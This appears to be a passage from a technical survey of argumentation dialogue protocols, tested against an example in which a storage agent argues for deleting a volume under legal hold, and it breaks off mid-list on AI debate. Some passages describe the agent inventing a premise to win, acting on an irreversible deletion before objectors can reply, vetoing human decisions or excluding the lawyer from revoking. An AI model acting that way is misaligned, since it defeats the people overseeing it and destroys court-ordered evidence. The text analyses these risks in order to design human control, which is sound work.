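In Prakken's system, the relevant information is what the players have put forward and successfully defended. An argument counts as defended if none of its premises faces an unanswered "why" and nobody has retracted any part of it. Prakken proves that the proponent is currently winning exactly when an argument made for the claim is justified on the basis of the defended arguments. The result holds for finite dialogues in which nobody surrenders and the players have made every counterargument that their combined premises allow. He excludes surrenders because a player can surrender even when their arguments would have won the dispute.

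The theorem also requires the company to rank arguments so that if one defeats another, it still does so after the players add support for the premises of either. Weakest-link rankings violate this condition. Suppose the lawyer's argument about the hold defeats the agent's argument, and the lawyer then supports the hold with an unreliable register. A weakest-link ranking might now put the lawyer's extended argument below the agent's, but the dialogue would still treat the attack as successful. There is a case for using weakest-link rankings to reason about facts, but a company that does so can't rely on this theorem.

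Fan and Toni define more cooperative dialogues for assumption-based argumentation. One of two agents states a claim, both then add to a single framework or pass, and the dialogue succeeds if the claim is acceptable in that framework. They define success under three semantics, including grounded, and prove that a dialogue succeeds if it follows certain protocols and passes a check. The storage agent would need the grounded version, because under the weakest of the three a claim can succeed when the arguments for and against it are tied.

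The main example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors discuss whether a boy committed murder. Two jurors together argue that he is innocent because nobody has proved him guilty. They reject the first witness because the second contradicts him, and the second because of poor eyesight. Their claim is acceptable given what they said. But a third juror might ask why a contradiction from a witness with poor eyesight should discredit anyone. Neither of the two raised that point, so it isn't in the framework and doesn't affect the result.

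A stronger kind of soundness requires that whatever the parties agree on is justified by all their beliefs taken together, including those they never mentioned. Prakken reports that Parsons and McBurney proved this for one protocol in 2003, and that Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud showed it fails for another.

A persuasion dialogue can fail when the facts needed for an objection are split between the parties. Suppose the agent knows that the billing service runs on a new server, and the engineer knows that services on new servers don't write to the log. Together these facts show that the log is incomplete, but neither party can make that argument alone. If the engineer accepts premises they have no argument against, the two can agree that the log is complete and the volume is unused. An exercise in Prakken has this structure, and its players follow every rule.

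None of these results guarantees that the winning claim is true. Fan and Toni state that agents may be untruthful and may contribute made-up rules. If the storage agent invents the date the hold expired and the lawyer accepts it, the agent can win a sound dialogue and delete evidence that a court has ordered the company to keep. Even the stronger kind of soundness doesn't help if both parties are wrong about the same thing. The company has to check important premises against a source outside the dialogue, such as the court's records.

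### Endless why-questions

A player who has run out of objections can still ask "why?" about every new premise. If the agent answers that the log is complete because its configuration file lists every service, the objector can ask why the file is accurate, and then question whatever reason the agent gives. Each question puts the player who asked it back in the lead until the other player answers it.

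This works for the agent too. In move 10 it took the lead just by asking why the lawyer thought there was a hold. If the company let the agent act whenever its claim was in, the agent could ask that question on a Friday evening and delete the volume before the lawyer saw the question. An agent that can take irreversible actions should have to wait until objectors have had reasonable time to reply.

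Prakken mentions two remedies for stalling. One is a context of facts that nobody may challenge, so that a chain of questions ends when it reaches one of them. The company might put the court's orders in the context but leave out the claim that the log is complete, for the same reason that this claim shouldn't be an axiom.

The other remedy is a referee who can reverse the burden of proof, so that a person who has challenged a statement has to argue against it. If the referee did this as soon as the engineer asked about the log, an engineer with a reasonable suspicion but no proof would lose. But once the agent has produced the configuration file and a recent test of it, asking the engineer to name a missing service seems fair.

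In Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game, a 1990s model of civil pleading, a player can also challenge a challenge, which leaves the disputed claim for trial. The company could similarly keep the volume while a person inspects the log. This takes staff time but, unlike the other two remedies, can settle whether the log is complete.

### A party that never concedes

In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the proponent wins when the opponent concedes the claim, and the opponent wins when the proponent retracts it. A stubborn player can avoid losing by refusing to concede or retract until the other side gets tired. A software agent doesn't get tired, so this rule would favour it over a lawyer with limited time.

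Tracking which moves are in and which are out solves much of this problem. In the storage dialogue, the agent was losing from move 13 onwards. The company could have cancelled the deletion then without waiting for the agent to retract anything, just as a court can convict a defendant who maintains their innocence throughout the trial.

A player who won't concede can still keep the dispute going by finding new arguments. People and agents can look things up during a dialogue, so they seldom run out of things to say. Prakken expects realistic dialogues will often end because someone decides to stop them. Walton and Krabbe's permissive system stops after a fixed number of turns. But with a simple limit, the result can depend on who moves last. The agent would have won the storage dispute if it had ended after twelve moves, but the objectors would have won after thirteen.

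It would be safer to let the agent delete the volume only when its claim is in and every objector has had a chance to reply and has passed. The jurors' dialogue in Fan and Toni ends this way, with both agents passing. But an objector could block the deletion forever by never passing, so the company would also need a deadline after which a person decides.

### An objector who misses a move

An objector can lose because nobody noticed an available argument. In move 5, the agent said that the log is complete and contains no reads from the last 90 days. Suppose that in move 8 it had also said that the auditors copied the data to another archive last month. Copying the data involves reading the volume, so the objectors could argue that the log is incomplete. If none of them connected the two statements, and they had no other argument, the agent would win.

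This is why Prakken's theorem requires the players to have made every counterargument that their premises allow. He calls it a strong condition, and few people arguing with a storage agent would meet it. It helps that players can return to earlier moves, because the missing argument attacks a premise from move 5 but only becomes available after move 8.

A program could also search for such arguments. Some systems feed all the premises that nobody has challenged or retracted into a separate solver, which works out whether the claim follows. Prakken prefers to build the logic into the dialogue rules, because he thinks this gives a more realistic model of how people argue. For an irreversible action, the company could do both, letting people argue under the dialogue rules and running the solver before the agent deletes anything. If the solver found the conflict between moves 5 and 8, the company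 could reopen the dialogue.

Objectors can also lose by conceding too much. If the lawyer, who knows nothing about logs, had conceded in reply to move 5 that the log is complete, the engineer could not later have challenged that premise there, because the two share the role of opponent. Prakken leaves dialogues with more than two participants to future work. For now, the company could give each objector a separate dialogue with the agent, so that the lawyer's mistake affects only the lawyer's own case, and allow the deletion only if the agent wins every dialogue.

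## Deliberation dialogues: agreeing on what to do

The persuasion dialogue about the storage volume ended when the agent retracted its claim. The data was safe, but the company was still paying to store it, and nobody had decided what to do about the cost. A persuasion dialogue settles whether to accept one claim, and nobody has to suggest a replacement if that claim is rejected.

That is a poor fit for an objector who accepts every premise. Suppose the log is complete, nobody uses the volume, and deleting it would lower the bill. A research team may still want the data for a study next year, which is a goal the agent hasn't considered. An engineer may know of another option, archive storage at a tenth of the price. A lawyer may add the constraint that the company must be able to produce the data until a lawsuit ends. Each of them could successfully rebut "the agent should delete the volume",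 but that would only leave the volume where it is.

A deliberation dialogue starts from an open question about what to do. *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) distinguishes it from persuasion and negotiation. Nobody starts out committed to an answer, whereas the proponent in a persuasion dialogue does. Negotiators may gain by hiding information, but deliberation depends on sharing it, and if the participants refuse to share it, the paper classifies the discussion as a negotiation.

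Sharing information matters because the best option for a group may look poor to each member. Suppose the engineer knows that archive storage is cheap but takes twelve hours to return a file, and assumes a court would not wait that long. The lawyer knows the court allows two weeks, but has never heard of archive storage. Neither has a good argument for archiving the volume until they talk. If people could propose only what they can already justify, the option might never come up. Hitchcock and colleagues see a use even for whimsical proposals, which can prompt people to discuss creative alternatives.

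### The eight-stage model

McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007) developed an influential model of such dialogues in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, extending their 2001 version. The participants discuss a governing question, such as "What should we do about the cost of this volume?", using six types of sentence:

- An action is something that somebody could do, such as deleting the volume.
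- A goal is a future state that somebody wants, such as a lower storage bill.
- A constraint limits the possible actions, as the lawsuit does.
- A perspective is a criterion for judging actions, such as cost.
- A fact describes a possible state of affairs, such as 90 days without a read.
- An evaluation judges an action against a goal, constraint or perspective, as in "deletion is the cheapest option".

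The dialogue has eight stages:

1. Open: somebody raises the governing question and at least one other person joins.
2. Inform: the participants discuss the question, goals, constraints, perspectives and facts.
3. Propose: they suggest actions.
4. Consider: they comment on the proposals from different perspectives.
5. Revise: they change the proposals, or the goals, constraints, perspectives or question behind them.
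6. Recommend: somebody puts one action to the group for acceptance.
7. Confirm: everybody confirms that they accept it.
8. Close: the dialogue ends.

The participants can return to most stages as often as they like. They must share some information before proposing anything, make a proposal before considering, revising or recommending one, and recommend an action before confirming it. A dialogue can open and close properly without producing a decision, so the company has to decide what the agent does then.

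Apart from the moves for opening and entering a dialogue, Hitchcock and colleagues define these:

| Move | When it is legal | Effect on the speaker's commitment store |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a sentence | At any time | None |
| Assert a sentence | At any time | Adds the sentence |
| Prefer one action to another | After somebody has asserted an evaluation of each | Adds the preference |
| Ask a person to justify a sentence | After that person has asserted it | None |
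| Move that the group adopt an action | After somebody has proposed or asserted it | Adds the action |
| Retract an assertion, preference or motion | After making it | Removes it |
| Withdraw from the dialogue | At any time | None |

Anyone asked to justify a sentence must either retract it or try to persuade the questioner. Because of the condition on preferences, nobody can say "I'd rather delete it" until the group has evaluations to dispute. McBurney and colleagues later added a move for rejecting a proposal.

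### From deletion to an archive

In the following dialogue, everyone accepts the agent's facts. The volume costs $40 a month where it is.

| No. | Stage | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | The agent asks what to do about the cost of the volume. Finance, the engineer and the lawyer enter. |
| 2 | Inform | The agent proposes the goal of a lower bill and asserts that nobody has read the volume in 90 days. |
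| 3 | Inform | Finance proposes cost as a perspective. |
| 4 | Propose | The agent proposes deleting the volume. |
| 5 | Propose | The engineer proposes leaving it where it is. |
| 6 | Consider | Finance asserts that deletion would cost nothing and that leaving it would cost $40 a month. |
| 7 | Inform | The lawyer asserts that the company must be able to produce the data until the lawsuit ends. |
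| 8 | Inform | The agent asks the lawyer to justify this, and the lawyer persuades it by citing a court order. |
| 9 | Consider | The lawyer asserts that deletion would violate the constraint. |
| 10 | Revise | The engineer proposes moving the volume to archive storage. |
| 11 | Consider | Finance asserts that this would cost $4 a month, and the lawyer asserts that it satisfies the constraint. |
| 12 | Consider | The agent prefers archiving the volume to leaving it where it is. |
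| 13 | Recommend | The agent moves that the group archive the volume, and the others assert that action. |
| 14 | Confirm | All four assert it again. |
| 15 | Close | The participants withdraw. |

The lawyer's constraint defeated the old proposal and led to a better one. Hitchcock and colleagues take this pattern from the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp. In one of their examples, critics of a law permitting euthanasia argue that malicious relatives could abuse it, and its supporters respond by requiring the patient to be of sound mind and to consent in advance.

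The agent never had to retract "delete the volume", because proposing it had created no commitment. But the 2001 rules provide no way to withdraw a bare proposal, so deletion remained an option that anyone could have moved until the group confirmed the archive. A company using these rules would want a way to remove proposals that violate a constraint.

The wording of the governing question also limits which proposals count as answers. If the agent had asked "Should we delete this volume?", archiving would not have been an answer. The rules let the participants replace the question, since entering a dialogue doesn't commit anyone to it, but someone first has to notice that it is too narrow.

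A decision needs unanimous agreement, and the first motion to get it is adopted. Godden and Wells (2022) point out in *Burdens of Proposing* that a group can therefore settle on an acceptable action when everyone would have preferred another. If somebody had moved "leave it where it is" after move 9 and all four had agreed, the dialogue would have ended before the engineer mentioned the archive, and they would have needed a new one to reconsider.

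### Linking the choice to the arguments

In the eight-stage model, the participants could refute every reason for archiving the volume and still vote for it. Kok, Meyer and colleagues criticise the model for discarding the arguments in this way. Their alternative, *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, gives each proposal its own tree of replies and labels each move in or out, much as Prakken does for persuasion. A proposal is justifiable if it is in, invalid if its proposer has dropped it, and defensible otherwise.

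In their example, three agents are choosing a restaurant. One supports the bistro for its steaks and another for its seafood. The third objects that the bistro no longer serves steak, but the seafood argument keeps the proposal "in". The pizzeria is only "defensible" because a complaint about its dull toppings has not been refuted. These labels give a provisional ranking, which the group can combine with its members' preferences.

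This system also keeps one objector's concession from binding the others, because a concession settles a point only once every participant has made it.

However, the participants must agree on a common goal before they start, and every argument for a proposal must show how it achieves that goal. The engineer could propose an archive, but the research team could not add the goal of keeping old data. Kok and colleagues leave arguments about goals to an extension. The eight-stage model is better for someone who objects that the agent has the wrong goal.

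### Does a proposal need a defence?

Douglas Walton and several co-authors held that a person who proposes an action has no burden of proof, because proposing it only puts it up for consideration. The burden begins when somebody recommends the action as the one to take, and the dialogue then shifts to persuasion. Walton, Toniolo and Norman went further, arguing that people need not retract even indefensible proposals.

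Godden and Wells disagree, because people do object to proposals as proposals. For example, they can reasonably ask how an outlandish plan could work. Godden and Wells conclude that a recommender must show that the group *should* take the action, while a proposer, if challenged, must show that the group *could* take it. The action has to be possible in four ways, which they call worldly, deontic, instrumental and practical. For the archive, the questions might be whether such storage exists, whether policy permits it, whether it would lower the bill, and whether anybody has the time and access to move the data. A proposer can also reduce the burden by admitting doubt, as in "this may not be feasible, but could we archive it?"

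On their reading, the 2007 model assigns the burdens almost the other way round. Participants can ask for justification only in the Inform and Consider stages, so proposers may have to defend their proposals, but recommendations are simply put to a vote. The 2001 rules are laxer still, because participants can ask for justification only of assertions. The agent could propose deleting the volume and move that the group do it without having to give a reason before the vote.

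That would be a bad rule for an agent that can produce proposals with almost no effort. If it proposed 300 deletions overnight and each took a person five minutes to assess, the company would need 25 hours of staff time. The agent can check its permissions and the register of legal holds in seconds, so it should do that before proposing anything. The company should be more tolerant of the engineer's half-formed idea about an archive, and could require the agent to investigate it even though the engineer proposed it.

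A message's label doesn't determine which burden applies. If an agent "suggests" a deletion but will carry it out on Friday unless somebody objects, it has in effect recommended the deletion and should have to defend it as a recommendation.

### Finding out and explaining

Deliberation often stalls because nobody knows a relevant fact. The participants can then switch to an inquiry, in which they must not appeal to their goals. For example, wanting a lower bill is a reason to delete the volume, but not evidence that the log is complete.

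Black and Hunter's *An Inquiry Dialogue System* defines two kinds of inquiry dialogue. In an argument inquiry, two agents combine their beliefs to build an argument that neither could build alone. In a warrant inquiry, the agents build a tree of arguments and counterarguments to find out whether an argument is ultimately acceptable.

An argument inquiry could uncover the gap in the log that persuasion missed when the agent and the engineer each knew half of the evidence. The engineer's rule that services on new servers don't write to the log leads them to ask whether any service runs on a new server. The agent answers that the billing service does, which completes an argument that the billing service doesn't write to the log. A warrant inquiry would then look for counterarguments, such as evidence that somebody has since connected the new servers to the log.

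Most dialogue systems only define which moves are legal. Black and Hunter also supply a strategy that selects a single move at each turn, and they prove that the outcome matches what one agent would conclude from both agents' combined beliefs. The agents could instead pool all their beliefs, but privacy concerns may prevent this, and the volume of information may make it impractical. Black and Hunter had medicine in mind, where a predictable outcome is an advantage.

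The guarantee depends on both parties following the strategy and on each having a finite list of beliefs in a formal language. An engineer has no such list, so the method would work better between two software agents than between an agent and a person. The agent could still use the method's main idea and ask the engineer for whatever facts an argument lacks.

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents an inquiry game for people and software. The game separates three requests that an ordinary "why?" doesn't distinguish. A participant asks for an explanation when they accept a statement but don't understand why it is true, a justification when they don't accept it, and a clarification when they don't understand a term.

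In their invented example, a psychologist attributes a patient's fatigue and weight gain to depression, while an endocrinologist suspects an underactive thyroid because of her dry skin and family history. The psychologist is persuaded and suggests tests. When the other two participants want to close the discussion without addressing one of these suggestions, the psychologist refuses until they discuss it. The endocrinologist then explains why that test is unnecessary for now, and all three agree to close. A storage agent that needed everyone's consent to close a discussion could not ignore an awkward question from the lawyer.

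Shaheen and colleagues built a web prototype and found in a formative user study that the game met medical experts' needs for collaboration. This is evidence that experts could use the game, but not that it leads to better diagnoses. The example also shows that inquiry and deliberation can be hard to separate, since the doctors end up deciding which tests to order.

Explanation dialogues have the narrower aim of giving the questioner satisfactory information. *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2024) describes a protocol in which an explainer offers an explanation, the other party questions it, and the explainer responds. The protocol combines elements of persuasion with seeking and giving information. Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer's success in answering the questions corresponds to membership of an admissible set of arguments.

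Admissibility is too weak a standard for deleting data. When the arguments for deletion and for a legal hold are tied, both are admissible, so the agent could successfully explain the deletion without having won the dispute. An explanation can help the lawyer find an objection, but a successful one shouldn't count as permission to act.

### Moving between types of dialogue

Prakken notes that information seeking, deliberation and negotiation can all turn into persuasion. This happened at move 8, when the agent asked the lawyer to justify the constraint. Castagna and colleagues list four ways to combine dialogues:

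- Iteration repeats the same dialogue.
- Sequencing finishes one dialogue before starting the next.
- Parallelization runs two at once.
- Embedding interrupts one dialogue for another and then resumes it where it stopped.

Move 8 is an embedding. If the company ran the dialogues in sequence instead, the group might choose an action first and find out about the court order afterwards. Running them in parallel would save time, because the engineer could investigate the log while finance compared prices. But nobody should recommend an action until both dialogues had finished.

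Some systems switch between types of dialogue through control dialogues, in which the participants discuss which dialogue to open or close. The Explanation–Question–Response protocol instead combines the types in one set of rules, which makes it simpler to implement.

An embedded dialogue is awkward to handle when it ends in deadlock. Suppose the lawyer can't find the court order and the agent isn't persuaded. Hitchcock and colleagues require the lawyer to retract the constraint or try to persuade the agent, but that doesn't settle what happens if the attempt fails. For a deletion, the company should keep the constraint in force when the deliberation resumes, until somebody shows that it doesn't apply.

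People can also change the type of dialogue without saying so. If finance offers to support the deletion in return for a larger travel budget, the group has moved from deliberation to negotiation. That may be harmless for storage costs, but the lawyer should not be able to trade away a court order.

### Who has the last word

Deliberation seems to treat the agent as an equal partner. Hitchcock and colleagues present this as an advantage of their eight-stage model over TRAINS, a 1990s system in which a computer helped a person schedule rail freight. The designers of TRAINS put the user's goal above all others, whereas the eight-stage model doesn't assume that any participant's goal matters more.

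The objection is serious under a unanimity rule, because the agent then has a veto, and a procedure for correcting an agent shouldn't require the agent's consent. If finance, the engineer and the lawyer all wanted to archive the volume, the agent could block them by staying silent.

But the agent can have an equal right to speak without an equal say in the decision. It may know something the others would want to hear, such as that the archive has been losing files. Kok and colleagues leave the final choice to a separate rule, which can be a vote, a formula or an authority, even a "dictator agent". For storage, the authority should be a person. The company has to state this explicitly, because some designs give the choice to someone else. Shaheen and colleagues describe a system by Black and Atkinson in which the proponent makes the final decision according to its own preferences, so an agent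 acting as proponent could hear every objection and still delete the volume.

Authority can also be part of the moves themselves. In *Retraction and revocation in agent deliberation dialogs*, McBurney and Parsons have each proposal specify the action, the condition for carrying it out, who will act, and who may revoke it. The last two items distinguish four kinds of speech:

| Kind of speech | Who acts | Who may revoke it |
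|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The speaker | The speaker or the hearer |
| Promise | The speaker | The hearer |
| Entreaty | The hearer | The hearer |
| Command | The hearer | The speaker |

The lawyer could command the agent to keep the volume until the lawsuit ends, and only the lawyer could lift that command. For a deletion, the company would want any participant to be able to revoke the command, including the agent, which should be free to stop if it discovers a mistake halfway through.

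McBurney and Parsons designed this scheme for conversations between machines, and using it with people would require changes. Whoever makes a proposal chooses who may revoke it, so the agent could leave the lawyer out. The company should set a minimum list of people who may revoke each kind of action. Under their sample rule, the dialogue ends as soon as everyone agrees, even if the action is days away. A lawyer who learned of a new court order on Thursday would need a way to stop a deletion scheduled for Friday.

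McBurney and Parsons argue against tying the power to revoke to fixed roles, because that power depends on what participants have said and can change during a dialogue. This is reasonable for software agents arranging their own work. But when a person is supposed to control an agent, it is useful to keep some roles fixed so that the agent can't argue its way into a different one.

Giving a person the final decision achieves little if that person approves everything. The GDPR article that lets people contest automated decisions also gives them a right to human intervention. In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, McBurney and Parsons doubt that European courts would accept a human added to the process who never rejected anything.

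The company also has to decide who has the final say on each subject. A finance manager with authority over the whole decision could order the deletion despite the court order, and the agent would be following the protocol if it obeyed. Dividing the authority by subject would be safer. The lawyer would decide whether a legal constraint applies, and finance would choose among the options that satisfy it.

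## What it costs to compute and to argue

A company whose agent proposes 300 deletions a night needs a program that quickly works out which arguments stand. It also needs disputes to be short enough for the lawyer to take part. Theorists have mostly studied the program's running time, but with a language model agent, running the model and people's time are likely to cost the company far more than running the program.

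### Deciding which arguments are accepted

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions into complexity classes, according to how fast the work grows with the size of the input:

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
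- coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such a proof.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an X such that every Y passes a quick test?"
- Π₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y that passes a quick test?"

A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. No known algorithm answers every NP-complete question in polynomial time, and in the worst cases each extra argument can multiply the running time.

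*Complexity Results and Algorithms for Bipolar Argumentation* (Karamlou, Čyras and Toni, 2019) collects the known results for admissible, preferred and stable semantics. The grounded row below follows from Dung's method of applying *F* repeatedly. Each round takes polynomial time, and every round but the last adds at least one argument.

| Semantics | Credulous (in at least one extension) | Sceptical (in every extension) | Source |
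|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | P | Dung's method |
| Admissible | NP-complete | Always "no" | Karamlou and colleagues |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Karamlou and colleagues |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Karamlou and colleagues |

No argument belongs to every admissible set, because the empty set is admissible. An argument belongs to every preferred extension exactly when each admissible set that lacks it is contained in a larger admissible set. This condition has the form "for every X, there is a Y", so the problem of deciding whether it holds is in Π₂ᵖ.

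Grounded semantics, the cautious standard that suits irreversible actions, therefore also requires the least computation. With 1,000 arguments and 10,000 attacks, even a naive program needs only about 20 million simple steps, which take a computer about a second.

Credulous acceptance is harder because the replies that defend an argument may conflict with each other. The standard proof starts from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a formula true. Take the formula "(*p* or *q*) and (not *p* or not *q*)". A program can turn it into an argumentation framework as follows:

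1. Create the arguments *p*, not *p*, *q* and not *q*, and make each attack its opposite.
2. Create one objection for each bracket, and let the arguments named in that bracket attack it.
3. Create the argument Delete, and let both objections attack it.

A set that defends Delete must answer both objections without containing an argument and its opposite. The set {Delete, *p*, not *q*} does this, since *p* answers the first bracket's objection and not *q* answers the other, and each defends itself against its opposite. In general, Delete belongs to an admissible set exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast method for credulous acceptance would also solve satisfiability quickly. Credulous acceptance is also in NP, because a program can quickly check that a proposed set is conflict-free and defends its members.

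Disputes take this form when the agent draws its replies from pairs of contradictory records and must choose which records to trust so that it can answer every objection. Grounded semantics avoids this search by accepting none of the conflicting records.

Listing every extension can take even longer. Twenty unrelated ties already produce 2²⁰ preferred extensions, which is about a million.

### Easier graphs, and arguments built from rules

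If the attacks contain no cycle, the grounded, preferred and stable extensions coincide, and every question in the table becomes easy. *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, by Dvořák and Dunne, surveys other graph properties that make these questions easier to compute. Karamlou and colleagues prove that bipolar frameworks, which add supports to the attacks, fall into the same complexity classes as Dung's under several interpretations of support, with a variant of stable semantics in place of the original.

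All of this assumes somebody has already listed the arguments. If a program has to build them, the amount of computation depends on the logic. *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) studies full propositional logic, where an argument is a consistent set of premises that entails a conclusion and includes no unnecessary premises. Deciding whether a knowledge base contains an argument for a given conclusion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether it contains an argument against a premise of another argument is just as hard.

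Checking for superfluous premises has also been classified as Π₂ᵖ-complete, but the proof uses premises that contradict each other. If the premises are consistent, a program only has to leave out each one in turn and test whether the rest still entail the conclusion, which puts the task in NP.

Parsons and colleagues trace the difficulty to proof in propositional logic, and note that a program can find proofs in polynomial time if it uses only Horn clauses, which are rules such as "if *a* and *b*, then *c*". The storage agent's rules are about that simple. Even so, there can be many arguments to consider. If a conclusion needs ten premises and each follows from either of two rules, there are 1,024 arguments for it.

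Graphs with numerical strengths avoid this search. Yin and colleagues note that a program can evaluate a QBAF without cycles in linear time, so doubling the graph only doubles the work. In a graph with cycles, even a simple tie can keep the calculation from settling. Suppose Delete and Hold attack each other, both have a base score of 1, and the company uses DF-QuAD. Each update sets an argument's strength to 1 minus the other's, so both alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

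With base scores of 0.9, the same tie settles at about 0.47 each. The known conditions that guarantee convergence require strong assumptions about base scores or the number of attackers. But in every known case where the scores fail to converge, replacing the jumps with gradual change has made them converge. In the tie with base scores of 1, for example, both arguments then settle at 0.5.

### The smallest correction

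An objector who has lost may want to know the smallest change that would make their argument win. Researchers call this problem extension enforcement, and Ringo Baumann's *What does it take to enforce an argument?* (2012) frames it as a question of minimal change. The answer depends on which changes are allowed, such as adding an argument, or adding or removing an attack.

Suppose the lawyer wants "keep the volume" accepted, and the agent has twelve arguments against it. The lawyer has thirty possible replies. Each reply would answer several of the agent's arguments, but an unanswered challenge to its evidence currently defeats it. If the lawyer can only repair replies, the smallest correction is to repair the fewest replies that together answer all twelve arguments.

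This is the set cover problem, whose yes-or-no version is NP-complete. Finding the smallest change can therefore be hard even under grounded semantics, where checking any one proposed change is easy. With twelve arguments, a computer can easily track all 4,096 combinations of answered and unanswered arguments, but with several hundred it might have to use a correction that works but isn't the smallest.

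The formally smallest change may also be useless in practice. If the lawyer can add arguments freely, one unattacked argument that attacks every argument on the agent's side is enough to change the decision. But in a framework such as ASPIC+, the lawyer would still need premises and rules to build that argument.

### What solvers manage in practice

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) tests programs on these questions. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) presents the 2025 results. The organisers used 322 frameworks, each with at least 100 arguments. They chose the argument to test at random, leaving out arguments that attack themselves or have no attackers, and allowed 20 minutes of processor time.

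A solver's score is its average running time in seconds, with each question it fails to answer in time counted as 2,400. The solver mu-toksia won the contest for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics with an average of 88, so it solved at least 311 of the 322 questions (97%). It also won for sceptical acceptance with an average of 127, so it solved at least 305 (95%). Sceptical acceptance is in a harder complexity class, but the difference in scores on these graphs was small.

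Most of the frameworks came from generators, so they may not resemble disputes about agents. But the storage dispute had about a dozen arguments, and a dispute with a hundred would be very long for people. Solver time is unlikely to be the obstacle at that scale, even under the semantics that take more computation. The organisers dropped grounded semantics from the competition in 2021.

Frameworks with rules were harder to solve. On 320 assumption-based frameworks, the best average for credulous acceptance was 294, which guarantees only that 88% were solved. However, 120 of those frameworks came from a generator designed to produce hard cases, so the results aren't directly comparable.

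Another contest is closer to a live dispute, because the solver must answer a series of questions about a framework that keeps changing. Only two solvers entered. The better one averaged 355 on credulous acceptance, so it ran out of time on at most 15% of the cases. The two solvers disagreed on one case in the sceptical contest.

A company can guard against such errors by asking for evidence. In the main contest, a solver that accepted an argument credulously also had to supply a set of arguments to support its answer, which the organisers checked. The agent could give the lawyer the same kind of evidence. Under grounded semantics, it could list the arguments in the order they were accepted, and anyone could check the list by hand.

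### How long a dialogue can last

Parsons and colleagues prove that all their dialogues end if each agent has a finite knowledge base and repeating a move ends the dialogue. These conditions alone still allow very long dialogues, because agents can assert sets of statements, and two agents with 500 statements each have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets between them.

The specific protocols do much better. In the persuasion protocol, the number of moves grows at most in proportion to the size of the larger knowledge base, and in the inquiry protocols it grows in proportion to the combined size of both. For these two agents, that means hundreds or perhaps a few thousand moves. Each move can still take a lot of computation, because the agent has to find an argument before it asserts anything. Thoughtful and sceptical agents need more computation than the others because they must also establish that the argument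 survives every attack they know of.

Short dialogues can miss the answer. Suppose the agent knows that the log is incomplete if the log server failed or if any service runs on a new server. The engineer knows that the billing service runs on a new server. Together they could prove that the log is incomplete. But in the simplest inquiry protocol, if the agent starts with the rule about the log server, the engineer has nothing to add and the dialogue ends. Parsons and colleagues offer a revised protocol in which a participant puts forward all its relevant rules at once and may pass. It keeps the same limit on length, but still doesn't guarantee that the participants find every available proof.

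A rule about relevance can make the result quick to evaluate. Parsons, McBurney and colleagues (2007), in *On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues*, consider dialogues in which every argument must be relevant and may attack at most one earlier argument. Nobody may put forward an argument that an earlier one already attacks. The arguments then form a tree, so a program can evaluate them from the leaves to the root. However, a court record that answers two objections would have to appear as two separate arguments.

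None of these limits applies directly to a language model agent or an engineer, because neither has a fixed list of beliefs. The company would therefore still need a deadline.

### What the language model costs

Writing arguments with a language model takes far more computing than running the program that evaluates them. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) measured this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* for ArgEval, a system that recommends treatments for a brain tumour. ArgEval builds one general QBAF for each treatment from clinical guidelines and reuses it for every patient.

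To build a graph, the model finds arguments for and against the treatment. It then gives each argument a base score and writes the condition under which the argument applies in a form that a program can test. If each of these two steps takes one call per argument, a graph with 20 arguments below the decision needs 40 calls, plus the calls used to find the arguments. For a new patient, the model only has to extract facts such as age from the case description. An ordinary program then removes the arguments that don't apply and computes the strengths.

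Dejl and colleagues compared ArgEval with asking the model directly and with ArgLLMs-O, which builds a new graph for every combination of patient and treatment. They used 360 invented patients and nine treatments, for a total of 3,240 recommendations. The table gives token counts for gpt-oss-20b. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads or writes. Depth is the number of layers of arguments below the decision, and the ranges cover different settings.

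| Method | Tokens read (millions) | Tokens written (millions) | Total per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 16.95 | 6.59 | 7,300 |
| ArgLLMs-O, depth 1 | 80.41–95.98 | 19.89–22.72 | 31,000–37,000 |
| ArgEval, depth 1 | 1.15–1.20 | 0.62–0.79 | 560–610 |
| ArgEval, depth 2 | 3.96–4.51 | 1.92–2.29 | 1,800–2,100 |

Building new graphs each time used more than four times as many tokens as asking directly, while reusing them used less than a third as many. ArgEval's totals include building its nine graphs, so its average would fall further with more patients. The totals leave out identifying the possible treatments, which all the methods shared. The figures for ArgLLMs-O are the better guide for an agent that faces a new kind of decision every time, because it would have no old graph to reuse.

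Even those costs are small compared with the cost of a person's time. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the most expensive method costs about four cents per recommendation. At $60 an hour, five minutes of an employee's time to read the graph costs $5. Dejl and colleagues stopped at two layers partly because deeper graphs would take users more mental effort.

### How much a person has to check

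Research on AI safety via debate offers one way to measure human effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly. Their main technique is cross-examination:

1. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step in a computation.
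2. The other, Bob, accepts the computation or points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs.

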